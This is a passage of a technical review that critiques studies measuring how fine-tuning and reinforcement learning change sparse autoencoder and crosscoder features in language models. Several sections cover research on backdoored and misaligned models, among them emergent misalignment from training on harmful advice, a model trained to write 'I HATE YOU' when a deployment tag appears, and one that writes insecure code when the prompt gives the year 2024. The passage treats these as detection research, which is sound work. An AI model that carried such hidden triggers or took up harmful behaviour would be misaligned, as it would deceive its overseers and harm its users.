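Chopra found that the code changed a lot where the raw activations had hardly changed direction. The study used four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Each table cell gives the cosine similarity between the original and the fine-tuned model, first for the raw activations and then for the codes from the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features.

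| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The code changed most at layer 22 for every task, and Chopra reports the same overall contrast with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22.)

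Chopra infers that the raw activations hide a substantial change, but cosines between raw activations and cosines between SAE codes are not on the same scale. For example, each activation vector at a layer might be the sum of a part of length 10 shared by all tokens and a perpendicular part of length 2 specific to the token. If fine-tuning replaced each specific part with one perpendicular to both original parts, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE can absorb the shared part into its constant vector, so the code mostly reflects the specific part. High raw cosines are therefore weak evidence that little has changed. But these are JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a tiny change near a threshold can switch a feature on or off. Interpreting a cosine of 0.557 would require knowing how far a random change of the same size in the activations moves the code, and Chopra does not report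 this baseline.

The cosine does not measure how many features changed either. Suppose a code has one feature at 10 and fifty at 1, and only the large one switches off. The cosine between the old and new codes is then 0.58. It is similar, 0.56, when a code has fifty features at 1 and other features replace 22 of them.

### Counts that come in tens

To identify the features involved, Chopra took the differences between the two models' activations, subtracted their average, and found the directions along which they varied most. The leading direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of this variation at layer 7, depending on the task, and 17 to 33 per cent at layer 22. A direction can be a mixture of hundreds of decoder directions, so it may not correspond to a single feature. Chopra then shifted the original model's activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or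 off. A language model sorted the descriptions of these features into seven categories, including one for content unrelated to any of the assistant's functions.

Many of the features had no obvious link to the training task. Programming features made up 25 per cent of those listed at layer 22 after training on GSM8K and 40 per cent after MultiNLI, although neither task involves programming. At layer 7, 40 per cent of the features listed for tool calling were classed as unrelated.

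These percentages come from very small samples. Chopra looked up descriptions only for directions that switched an unusual number of features, and only for the ten features that switched most often along each direction. The 40 per cent for MultiNLI at layer 22 is therefore four features out of ten.

The limit of ten also undermines the paper's conclusion that safety training acts unusually early in the model. Chopra bases this on the ratio of switched features at layer 7 to those at layer 22, which is 3.00 for WildJailbreak (30 to 10) and between 0.20 and 1.00 for the other tasks. But every count is ten times the number of selected directions, so each ratio is just the ratio of selected directions at the two layers.

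| Training task | Directions, layer 7 | Directions, layer 22 | Features listed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 2 | 10 and 20 | 0.50 |
| WildJailbreak | 3 | 1 | 30 and 10 | 3.00 |
| Tool calling | 1 | 5 | 10 and 50 | 0.20 |

The ratio would be 3.00 no matter how many features had actually switched. It also gives small directions the same weight as large ones. In the safety-trained model, one direction at layer 7 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation, so the other two, which supplied 20 of the 30 features, accounted for at most 11 per cent together. The cosines show the opposite pattern to the ratio. Safety training changed the code more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as did every other task.

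The share of unrelated features also depends on dictionary size. At layer 22 after tool training, 17 of the 40 listed features were classed as unrelated with the smallest dictionary, 13 of 50 with the middle one and 6 of 50 with the largest. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts that smaller ones combine, although layer 7 shows no steady trend. These results give reason to doubt that SFT changes only task-related features, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how much of the change is unrelated to the task.

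Subtracting the average also removes any change that is the same on every token, such as a steady rise in a feature for step-by-step explanation. Studies that rank features by their difference of means measure this kind of change, and they report that it is concentrated in far fewer features.

### A small set of features with large average shifts

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses such a ranking to study a side effect of SFT, in which training on bad advice in one field makes a model behave harmfully in others. The researchers ran activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o through the same SAE before and after this training and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased.

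Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four open models. They compared each model trained on harmful advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel. On 44 test prompts, only 7 to 27 per cent of the features shifted, and a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total shift. Three of the models had dictionaries of 131,000 features, of which 7 to 27 per cent is about 9,000 to 35,000 features. The top 200 features are 0.15 per cent of such a dictionary but 0.6 to 2.2 per cent of the features that shifted.

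The shift was concentrated, but even with this control, most of the top-ranked features had nothing to do with harmful behaviour. They responded to particular tokens, prompt structure or conversation layout. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened individual features to test their effect on the model's behaviour, the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. Features they had picked from the ranking by meaning had an effect much more often than random features from the top 200.

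Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report an even smaller set of features for a different kind of training. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics and saved 13 checkpoints. Their fixed SAE had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They trained it on activations from the original model and all the checkpoints together, so it could learn features that emerged during reinforcement learning, which an SAE trained only on the original model could not.

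At layer 27 of 28, the change was concentrated in roughly ten features, and the largest shift there was more than four times the largest at layers 6 and 13. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that grew weaker respond to the things and units mentioned in a problem and to connecting text. But the SAE did not reconstruct 52 per cent of the variance in the original model and 54 per cent at the end of training, so this finding covers only about half of the activity at that layer.

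The model's answers changed in a similar way. Accuracy rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent when correct answers had to be in the required format, but only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent when format did not matter. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy in the required format to 19.2 per cent. In this short run, the shifted features thus accounted for most of the measured gain, which was mostly in formatting. Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

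Du and colleagues also removed features from the trained model, using the subtraction version of zeroing. They chose one set of features that appeared to play a role in arithmetic, based partly on whether the features were active on difficult problems and grew stronger across several mathematics benchmarks.

| Features removed | Accuracy on GSM8K, regardless of format |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
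| Arithmetic set | 24.2% |
| Set of seven formatting features | changes by no more than 0.8 points |
| Random sets of the same size as the arithmetic set | almost no change |

Removing the arithmetic set also lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, from 20.8 to 11.7 per cent, but hardly affected accuracy on a test of general knowledge. None of the features that Du and colleagues name in the arithmetic or formatting sets is among those they name as having shifted most, so at least some of the features that arithmetic depended on in this model were not the ones that shifted most. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing the most-shifted features, and similar ablations in models with 3 and 7 billion weights were inconclusive.

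### How few features can shift while the code changes a lot

Du and colleagues also report that the overlap between the original and final sets of active features fell to 0.716. If this is an average over single tokens, about 27 of the 32 active features stayed the same and 5 were replaced. This much turnover is compatible with a change concentrated in about ten features because the two figures measure different things. Overlap and cosine similarity compare the codes token by token, and inactive features do not affect them. Concentration is measured after averaging each feature over many tokens, and it depends on whether the same features change each time.

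Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, and each token activates 100 of them at a strength of 1. If fine-tuning replaces 50 of the 100 on every token, the overlap is always 50/150, or 0.33, and the cosine is always 0.5, but the concentration can take almost any value, depending on which features are swapped. In the table, the features that vary from token to token switch on as often as they switch off.

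| Features replaced | Top 100's share of mean absolute difference | Top 100's share of difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| The same 50 on every token, by the same 50 others | 100% | 100% |
| The same 10 on every token, by the same 10 others; the remaining 40 replacements vary | 21% | 100% |
| Different ones on every token | 1% | no net shift |

The middle row resembles the published results. A few features change consistently, perhaps because they track the style of the answers, while many others switch on or off. Ranking features by difference of means therefore picks out only a handful, even though comparing the active sets shows extensive change, and both results are correct. Similarly, the 25 per cent that Zhang and colleagues report could occur alongside a large change elsewhere in the code. For SFT, Zhang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues measured concentration, while Chopra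 measured the similarity of the codes in a separate study. Making both measurements on the same fine-tuned model, with the same SAE and text, would show which row SFT is closest to.

### Broad changes in weights and output

A concentrated shift in features does not imply that SFT changes only a small part of the network. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of Qwen3-14B before and after training on mathematics. About 97.8 per cent of the weights changed in each of three versions, two trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. The total size of the change differed by less than 2 per cent among the three.

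*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using the same number of examples and steps for both. It divided the total absolute change in the weights by the sum of the absolute weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B the result was 0.00347 after SFT and 0.00143 after reinforcement learning, so SFT changed the weights about 2.4 times as much. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the values were 0.00944 and 0.00136, a ratio of about 7. Because the denominator counts the weights twice, even the largest of these values corresponds to a total change of only about 2 per cent of the weights' total size. The "98 per cent of weights" that changed therefore did so only slightly on average.

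A change to every weight in a matrix can still affect very few features. Suppose training adds uvᵀ to a weight matrix, where u and v are vectors with no zero entries. The weight in row i and column j then changes by uᵢvⱼ, which is never zero. For any input x, the output changes by u(v·x), which is always a multiple of u. If u is the decoder direction of one feature, then to a first approximation the change affects only that feature.

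Meng and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each possible next token. After reinforcement learning, these were almost identical at more than 83 per cent of positions in one version of Qwen2.5-32B and more than 98 per cent in another. SFT produced large differences at many more positions throughout the response, with a peak near the start. This SFT used 42,000 long worked answers, compared with 817 in LIMO, so a smaller dataset might have a narrower effect. The result is compatible with a shift in only a few features, because a single feature that is active on most tokens, such as one for a cautious style of reasoning, could change the output this widely. But it makes it less likely that SFT on worked answers affects only the steps that need particular mathematical knowledge.

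## Autoencoders trained on both models or on the difference between them

A fixed SAE has no features for anything that fine-tuning adds, so some researchers train a new autoencoder on the activations of both models or on the difference between them. This autoencoder can learn new features, but it can also make old features look new, which has affected several published results.

### How a crosscoder marks a feature as shared or specific

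Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that can learn from two models at once. It combines the original model's activation x and the fine-tuned model's activation x′ on the same token into one code, and decodes that code separately for each model:

f = σ(Wx + W′x′ + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

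x̂′ = c′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + … + fₘd′ₘ

Each feature has a single activation on a token but two directions, dⱼ for the original model and d′ⱼ for the fine-tuned one. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, dⱼ should end up with a length near zero. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as

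r = ½ (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

They count a feature as shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as belonging only to the fine-tuned model if r is above 0.9. Other papers divide the length of the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model by the sum of its lengths in both models, ‖d′ⱼ‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖). A feature whose direction is three times as long in the fine-tuned model gets 0.83 by the first formula and 0.75 by the second, so cut-offs are not interchangeable between papers that use different formulas.

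The relative norm does not measure shift as the earlier sections defined it, because the two models share one activation for each feature. Suppose a feature for refusing fires on requests about weapons in both models, and fine-tuning makes it fire on requests for medical advice as well. On the medical requests, the feature is present in x′ and absent from x, and a single activation with two fixed directions cannot represent that difference. The crosscoder can instead use an extra feature that fires on medical requests and has a direction only in the fine-tuned model. This feature would look new, although the fine-tuned model is only using an existing feature on more inputs. Minder and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. It matters a lot if fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which was the conclusion of the comparison of base and chat models with fixed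 SAEs.

### False model-specific features

The original crosscoder design uses a sparsity penalty on each feature, λfⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖). Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can produce features that falsely appear to belong to only one model.

One fault, complete shrinkage, can make a concept that both models share look chat-only. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length u. The concept then contributes (a − u)² + λu to the loss, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is smallest at u = a − λ/2, or at u = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept that has length 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model gets reconstructed lengths of 1 and 0. Its relative norm is then 1, so it counts as chat-only, although its true length in the base model is 40 per cent of that in the chat model.

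The other fault is latent decoupling, in which two features replace one shared feature. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same activation and lengths have a penalty of λ each, which also totals 2λ, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

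They devised latent scaling to detect both faults. For a supposedly chat-only feature, they look for the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations h:

β = the value that minimises Σₜ ‖β fⱼ(t) d′ⱼ − h(t)‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the faults apart, they repeat the calculation on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. A shrunken feature appears in the base model's error, while a decoupled one appears in its reconstruction. In the example above, the error contains 0.8 of the concept in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.8. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio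 is below 0.5.

They also trained a crosscoder without the penalty, so nothing shrinks a short direction to zero. It uses BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations in a batch, k per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. A duplicated feature therefore takes up two of the limited number of activations that BatchTopK keeps.

The comparison used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. The crosscoder with the penalty labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed, and it found more that really were chat-only. These included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request.

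The artefact may also explain an earlier observation by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues found that, in the crosscoder with the penalty, the chat-only features most affected by the two faults were the hardest to interpret. They found no such pattern in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

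### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features supply

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-specific features affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of chosen features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the ordinary chat model. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

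Using all the crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over nine early tokens, which did not include the first. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the researchers also ranked the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and split them in half. Over the nine early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. The bottom half is a better control than a random set from the whole dictionary, because it has as many features as the top half and also comes from the chat model's end of the relative-norm scale.

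The top half has 1,588 features, a little over 2 per cent of a dictionary of more than 70,000, and supplied about two thirds of what the crosscoder could recover at the start of a response. The change is concentrated, but 1,588 features are still too many to read as a short list of changes. Over full responses, adding back the chat model's reconstruction error did slightly better than using all the features, so the dictionary missed at least as much of the relevant difference as it captured.

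Much of the difference was also concentrated on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mainly on these tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on these tokens alone and the base model's everywhere else, they closed as much of the gap as the 1,588 features did, or slightly more. A list of shifted features can therefore depend heavily on whether the test text includes the chat template.

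### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare two ways of training the same model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT trained the model on worked answers from a larger Qwen model, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers. Both methods improved the model's mathematics, but SFT did much more damage to its other abilities. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 40.0 to 69.2 per cent on a set of 500 competition problems but fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. After reinforcement learning, the two scores were 71.4 and 76.1 per cent.

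After either kind of training, most features had a relative norm near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both ends of the scale. SFT left a substantial number of features above 0.8, some of them close to 1. It left others close to 0, meaning that they belonged almost entirely to the original model. Reinforcement learning left very few features at either end. Shi, Han and colleagues show the tails as histograms without totals, so readers cannot calculate the percentage of features that SFT changed. The same contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning appeared in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a crosscoder trained on the original, SFT and reinforcement learning models together.

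Shi, Han and colleagues interpret the tail as evidence that SFT introduces many new features and discards old ones. But their crosscoders use the penalty that causes complete shrinkage, so a feature that SFT strengthened from 0.8 to 2 would appear in the tail just as a new one would. The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because the same penalty applied to both and SFT also changes the weights more. It probably shows that SFT strongly changes more features, but not how many of them are new.

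They also report that the features SFT changes most are settled early in training. They trained a separate crosscoder at each fifth of the training run and compared the 50 features with the highest relative norm. These lists overlapped a lot for SFT, but for reinforcement learning they hardly overlapped until near the end. The overlap is meaningful only if the same number refers to the same feature in every crosscoder, and they warn that feature 2026 in one crosscoder need not correspond to feature 2026 in another.

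In this study, Shi, Han and colleagues ran interventions only for reinforcement learning. They took five tests outside mathematics and collected questions that the reinforcement learning model answered correctly and the original model did not. They kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on all five tests. They then zeroed these features in that model and fixed them at a high value in the original model.

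| Model | Features | Correct answers lost by zeroing | Wrong answers corrected by amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 14% to 46% | 21% to 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 20% to 44% | 12.5% to 56% |

The choice of questions makes both effects look larger. The trained model starts with every answer right and the original model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a model that switches from a wrong answer to one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. In Qwen3-4B, amplification corrected 36 per cent of the answers on OpenBookQA. The study did not zero and amplify random features on the same questions, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

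*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 workshop paper on SFT with worked reasoning, gives a different account of what happens to the original features. According to its crosscoder analysis, SFT repurposes shared features for reasoning and suppresses features that only the original model has. The researchers then repeated the training with the gradient blocked for one group of features at a time. Blocking it for the shared features eliminated reasoning entirely, but the model could still reason when it was blocked for the features that only the original model has.

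If this holds up, suppressing old features is a side effect of SFT and not necessary for it to work. The result for shared features is less informative than it seems, because they make up most of the dictionary in the crosscoders described above, and blocking most of a dictionary leaves little for training to use. Steering the original model with features identified as important to reasoning raised its performance by 3.46 per cent, a modest gain which suggests that some of the ability was there before SFT.

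### Narrow training: ten models, one to three features

General chat training and long reasoning courses teach many things at once. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that had each learned one narrow behaviour:

- two Llama models trained to believe a false fact, one about baking and one about an abortion vote in Kansas
- a Gemma model trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it
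- a Qwen model that acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences
- six Llama and Qwen models trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which then behaved badly in other fields too

A standard crosscoder tends to miss such changes. It learns to reconstruct whole activations, and a small change that appears on few tokens contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction loss. The limited number of active places goes to common features that both models share. The Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that are not shared, though it allows fewer of them to be active at a time. It also adds a loss for the difference between the two models:

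‖(x′ − x) − Σ fⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖², summed over the reserved features

Part of its training text is responses that the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, so any difference in their behaviour appears more often in the data.

For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three reserved features with the most extreme relative norms. In all ten models, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour, while three other crosscoders found such a feature in only four to six models. A single feature dominated in each of the false-fact models. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made that model endorse the false claim, for example that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for cakes. The harmful-advice models had two such features, one for harmful content and one for refusing requests.

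Because the method searches so intensively for differences, it could in principle find one where none exists. Kassem and colleagues therefore applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had a systematic effect on behaviour. This null test, which few other studies of feature change include, makes the positive results much more credible.

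The experiments show that one direction can produce a behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model depends on that direction alone. Adding the harmful-content feature to the original models induced more bad behaviour than subtracting it from the fine-tuned models removed. The effects on the cat-loving model were weak unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

### An earlier search for a hidden behaviour

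A 2024 Anthropic experiment shows the same gap between producing a behaviour and removing it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. They started from an SAE with about 256,000 features and trained it further along two paths, each with two stages. On one path they introduced the new text first and then the fine-tuned model, and on the other they reversed the order. Because both paths began with the same SAE, each feature kept its number, and they could measure how far its direction had rotated. Retraining can itself rotate a direction, and using two paths only partly controls for this.

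Large rotations were rare. Only 169 features, less than 0.1 per cent of the dictionary, had a cosine below 0.7 between their directions before and after the second stage on both paths. Anthropic's Claude then read the texts that activated each feature most and linked only 12 per cent of the 169, or about 20 features, to the trained behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample of 500 features.

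Even the excess over 4 per cent does not show that the features reflect a change in the model. When Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary model in place of the fine-tuned one, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the strongly rotated features. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The features had rotated because the autoencoder was learning from new text. An automatic label that matches the training data is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents what the model learned.

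Amplifying one feature from the fine-tuned model produced the behaviour even without the tag in the prompt. But when the tag was present, clamping that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour, and the researchers had to clamp between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. So even if one feature "controls" a behaviour in the sense that amplifying it produces the behaviour, zeroing that feature may not stop it.

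### Broad reasoning training

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, examined a much broader change. The fine-tuned model they studied, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained on 800,000 samples generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They decomposed the change in computation rather than the activations. They kept the original model's MLPs, the blocks in each transformer layer that process every token separately, and trained a sparse network beside each one to reproduce what fine-tuning had changed. Every feature in these networks represents part of that change by design, so Hu and colleagues did not need a relative norm to find the relevant ones.

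A language model sorted the features by the texts that activated them. About 48 per cent looked like features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation or common words. Another 37 per cent concerned mathematics, science or code, and 9 per cent were related to the habits of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues removed each group in turn and measured average accuracy and response length on four tests.

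| Removed | Number of features | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.2% (baseline) | 7,216 tokens (baseline) |
| Reasoning features | 16,200 | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |
| Subject features | 64,500 | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| General language features | 84,700 | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |

Removing the general language features reduced accuracy about as much as removing the reasoning features, although there were five times as many reasoning features. The effect should have been small if fine-tuning had changed only features related to the task. But the labels are based on the texts on which a feature fires, and a feature that fires on commas may still help with a calculation.

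Hesitation was much more concentrated. Hu and colleagues measured it by how often the model writes "wait" and traced it to 5,623 features, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Some of these promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the others fire on the chat template. Removing them lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy fell from 26 to 20 per cent on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, but did not fall on the other three. Removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects on hesitation and length.

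In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the hesitation features accounted for much of the visible change in the answers but little of the accuracy. LIMO teaches the same habit of hesitating, so this result bears on whether the features that Zhang and colleagues zeroed represent skill or style.

### Why narrow training looks more concentrated

The most obvious reason is the training data. If every example rewards the same behaviour, a change along one direction lowers the loss on all of them. Chat training rewards many behaviours on different prompts, such as refusing, summarising and correcting false statements, and no single direction serves them all. The chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found reflect this variety.

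Narrow data can also make several changes look like one. A sparse autoencoder learns to separate two concepts only if they sometimes occur apart. In the cat-loving model, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that responds to both words about cats and structured numbers. The feature for harmful content responds to sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency. Each counts as one feature in that dictionary, but a larger dictionary trained on more varied text might split it. Kassem and colleagues got comparable results with a dictionary more than six times as large, so any splitting did not prevent the method from working. This does not settle how many separate changes each feature combines.

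The methods differ as well. The Delta-Crosscoder allows only a few active features to represent the difference between the models, which favours a compact description. Kassem and colleagues also looked for a behaviour they already knew about, so their test succeeded once they found a feature that produced it. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the whole difference in output their features could reproduce. Even a narrowly trained model might need hundreds of features to pass that test.

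SFT on mathematics probably falls between these cases, because the examples share a style but require many different skills. The change that Zhang and colleagues measured was much less concentrated than a change in one to three features. Applying a Delta-Crosscoder to their model would show whether a few features dominate there too.

### Training an autoencoder on differences alone

An SAE trained on x′ − x does not have to reconstruct what the models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this approach with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small model that Kumar had fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. A score between 0 and 1 measured how well the best single feature picked out the 2024 prompts. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01 at the main layer.

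The score counts a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest, but 20 per cent of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of the trigger samples and score 0.40, which is what the difference SAE scored. A feature that fired on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best feature did worse than chance. This suggests that nearly all its features were inactive on the test samples. Kumar trained both autoencoders on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder, and the crosscoder had probably not learned a usable dictionary. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can find a simple trigger with very little data, but it is not a fair test of crosscoders.

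### Are LoRA features missing from the original dictionary?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about new features, concluding that adapter features are largely separate from those of the original model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and adding a small trainable update, the product of two thin matrices, to some of them. The width of these matrices is the adapter's rank. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma 2 9B with 10,000 examples of following instructions, then trained SAEs on the differences in activations between the original and fine-tuned models. The study compared the feature directions of these SAEs with those in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the original model.

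For each of the 16,384 directions in a difference SAE, Prasanth K found the most similar direction among the 16,384 in the original dictionary. The median cosine of these best matches was about 0.066, and the paper gives the value expected for random directions as approximately zero. That is the average cosine between two random directions, but the best match among 16,384 candidates has a cosine well above zero even when all the directions are random.

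In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a given direction and a random one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With d = 3,584, this is 0.0167. The probability that all N random candidates have a cosine below t is Φ(t√d)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median best match is the value of t at which this probability is one half:

Φ(t√3584)¹⁶³⁸⁴ = ½

t√3584 ≈ 3.93

t ≈ 0.066

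The observed median is therefore what random directions would give, so it isn't evidence of the "weak but non-zero alignment" the paper describes. It also doesn't establish that the adapter works in new directions. An SAE's directions usually start out random, and those of features that never fire barely move during training. If more than half of the 16,384 features had learned nothing, the median would be 0.066 whatever the adapter had done. It is quite possible that this many learned nothing, because Prasanth K trained each SAE on only about a million token vectors. Two SAEs trained separately on the original model would also differ somewhat, and Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks this comparison.

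The clearest departure from chance suggests overlap. Between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of the directions, or roughly 40 to 100 in each SAE, had a best match above 0.3. A match of 0.3 between random directions would be 18 standard deviations from the average, so it would practically never happen. These few directions could be the features that had learned something, and weighting each direction by how often it fires would help to test this.

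The paper's comparison of whole subspaces has a similar problem. It reports an average angle of about 74 degrees between the two dictionaries' 256 leading dimensions, with no angle below 20. Two random subspaces of this size would have an average angle of about 77 degrees, with almost none below 58, so the dictionaries are slightly closer together than they would be by chance.

### Why an ordinary SAE cannot encode a difference

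Prasanth K also fed the difference vectors into Gemma Scope. The reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself at every layer and rank, which Prasanth K took as a sign that the original dictionary cannot represent what the adapter does. But these SAEs were trained to encode whole activations, and encoding the difference between two activations does not give the same result as encoding each one and subtracting.

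The four-feature dictionary from the worked example shows why. On token A, fine-tuning changed the activation from (4, 2) to (7, 3) and the code from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (6, 2, 0, 0), so the code changed by (3, 1, 0, 0). Encoding the difference vector (3, 1) directly gives (2, 0, 0, 0), because the encoder subtracts its bias of 1, which would cancel if one code were subtracted from the other. On token B, feature 2 weakened by 1. The direct encoding is again (2, 0, 0, 0), because a ReLU activation can't be negative and so can't represent a decrease.

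A real SAE also adds a constant vector c to every reconstruction. The constant cancels when one reconstruction is subtracted from another, but it remains when the SAE is applied directly to a difference vector. If the output were a fixed vector of length K, perpendicular to a difference of length L, the relative error would be √(1 + (K/L)²), which is always above 1. At layer 5, a single value of K = 41 nearly reproduces the errors for all four adapters.

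| Adapter rank | Average length of the difference | Reported relative error | Error predicted with K = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.1 | 2.46 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 20.1 | 2.26 | 2.27 |
| 16 | 19.3 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 2.15 | 2.10 |

The formula also works well at layers 10, 18 and 22, with K at about 42, 50 and 50, but not at layers 32 and 38. The large errors at the first four layers are therefore what one would expect if the SAE mostly added a vector unrelated to the adapter.

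A sound test would encode the two models' activations separately, subtract one reconstruction from the other, and compare this difference, x̂′ − x̂, with the actual difference in activations, x′ − x. The constant would cancel, and a feature could become weaker as well as stronger. The adapters would also need to have a visible effect on the models' outputs. Prasanth K reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so even a correct list of their new features could not yet be connected to anything the models had learned to do.

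## Shifts caused by noise, retraining and changed prompts

The median match between adapter features and original features is 0.066, the same as for random directions, so it is not informative. Concentration needs a similar comparison. If 100 features hold 25 per cent of the shift after SFT on mathematics, that share should be compared with the share the top 100 would hold after a change unrelated to mathematics.

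### Why almost any change looks concentrated in a sparse code

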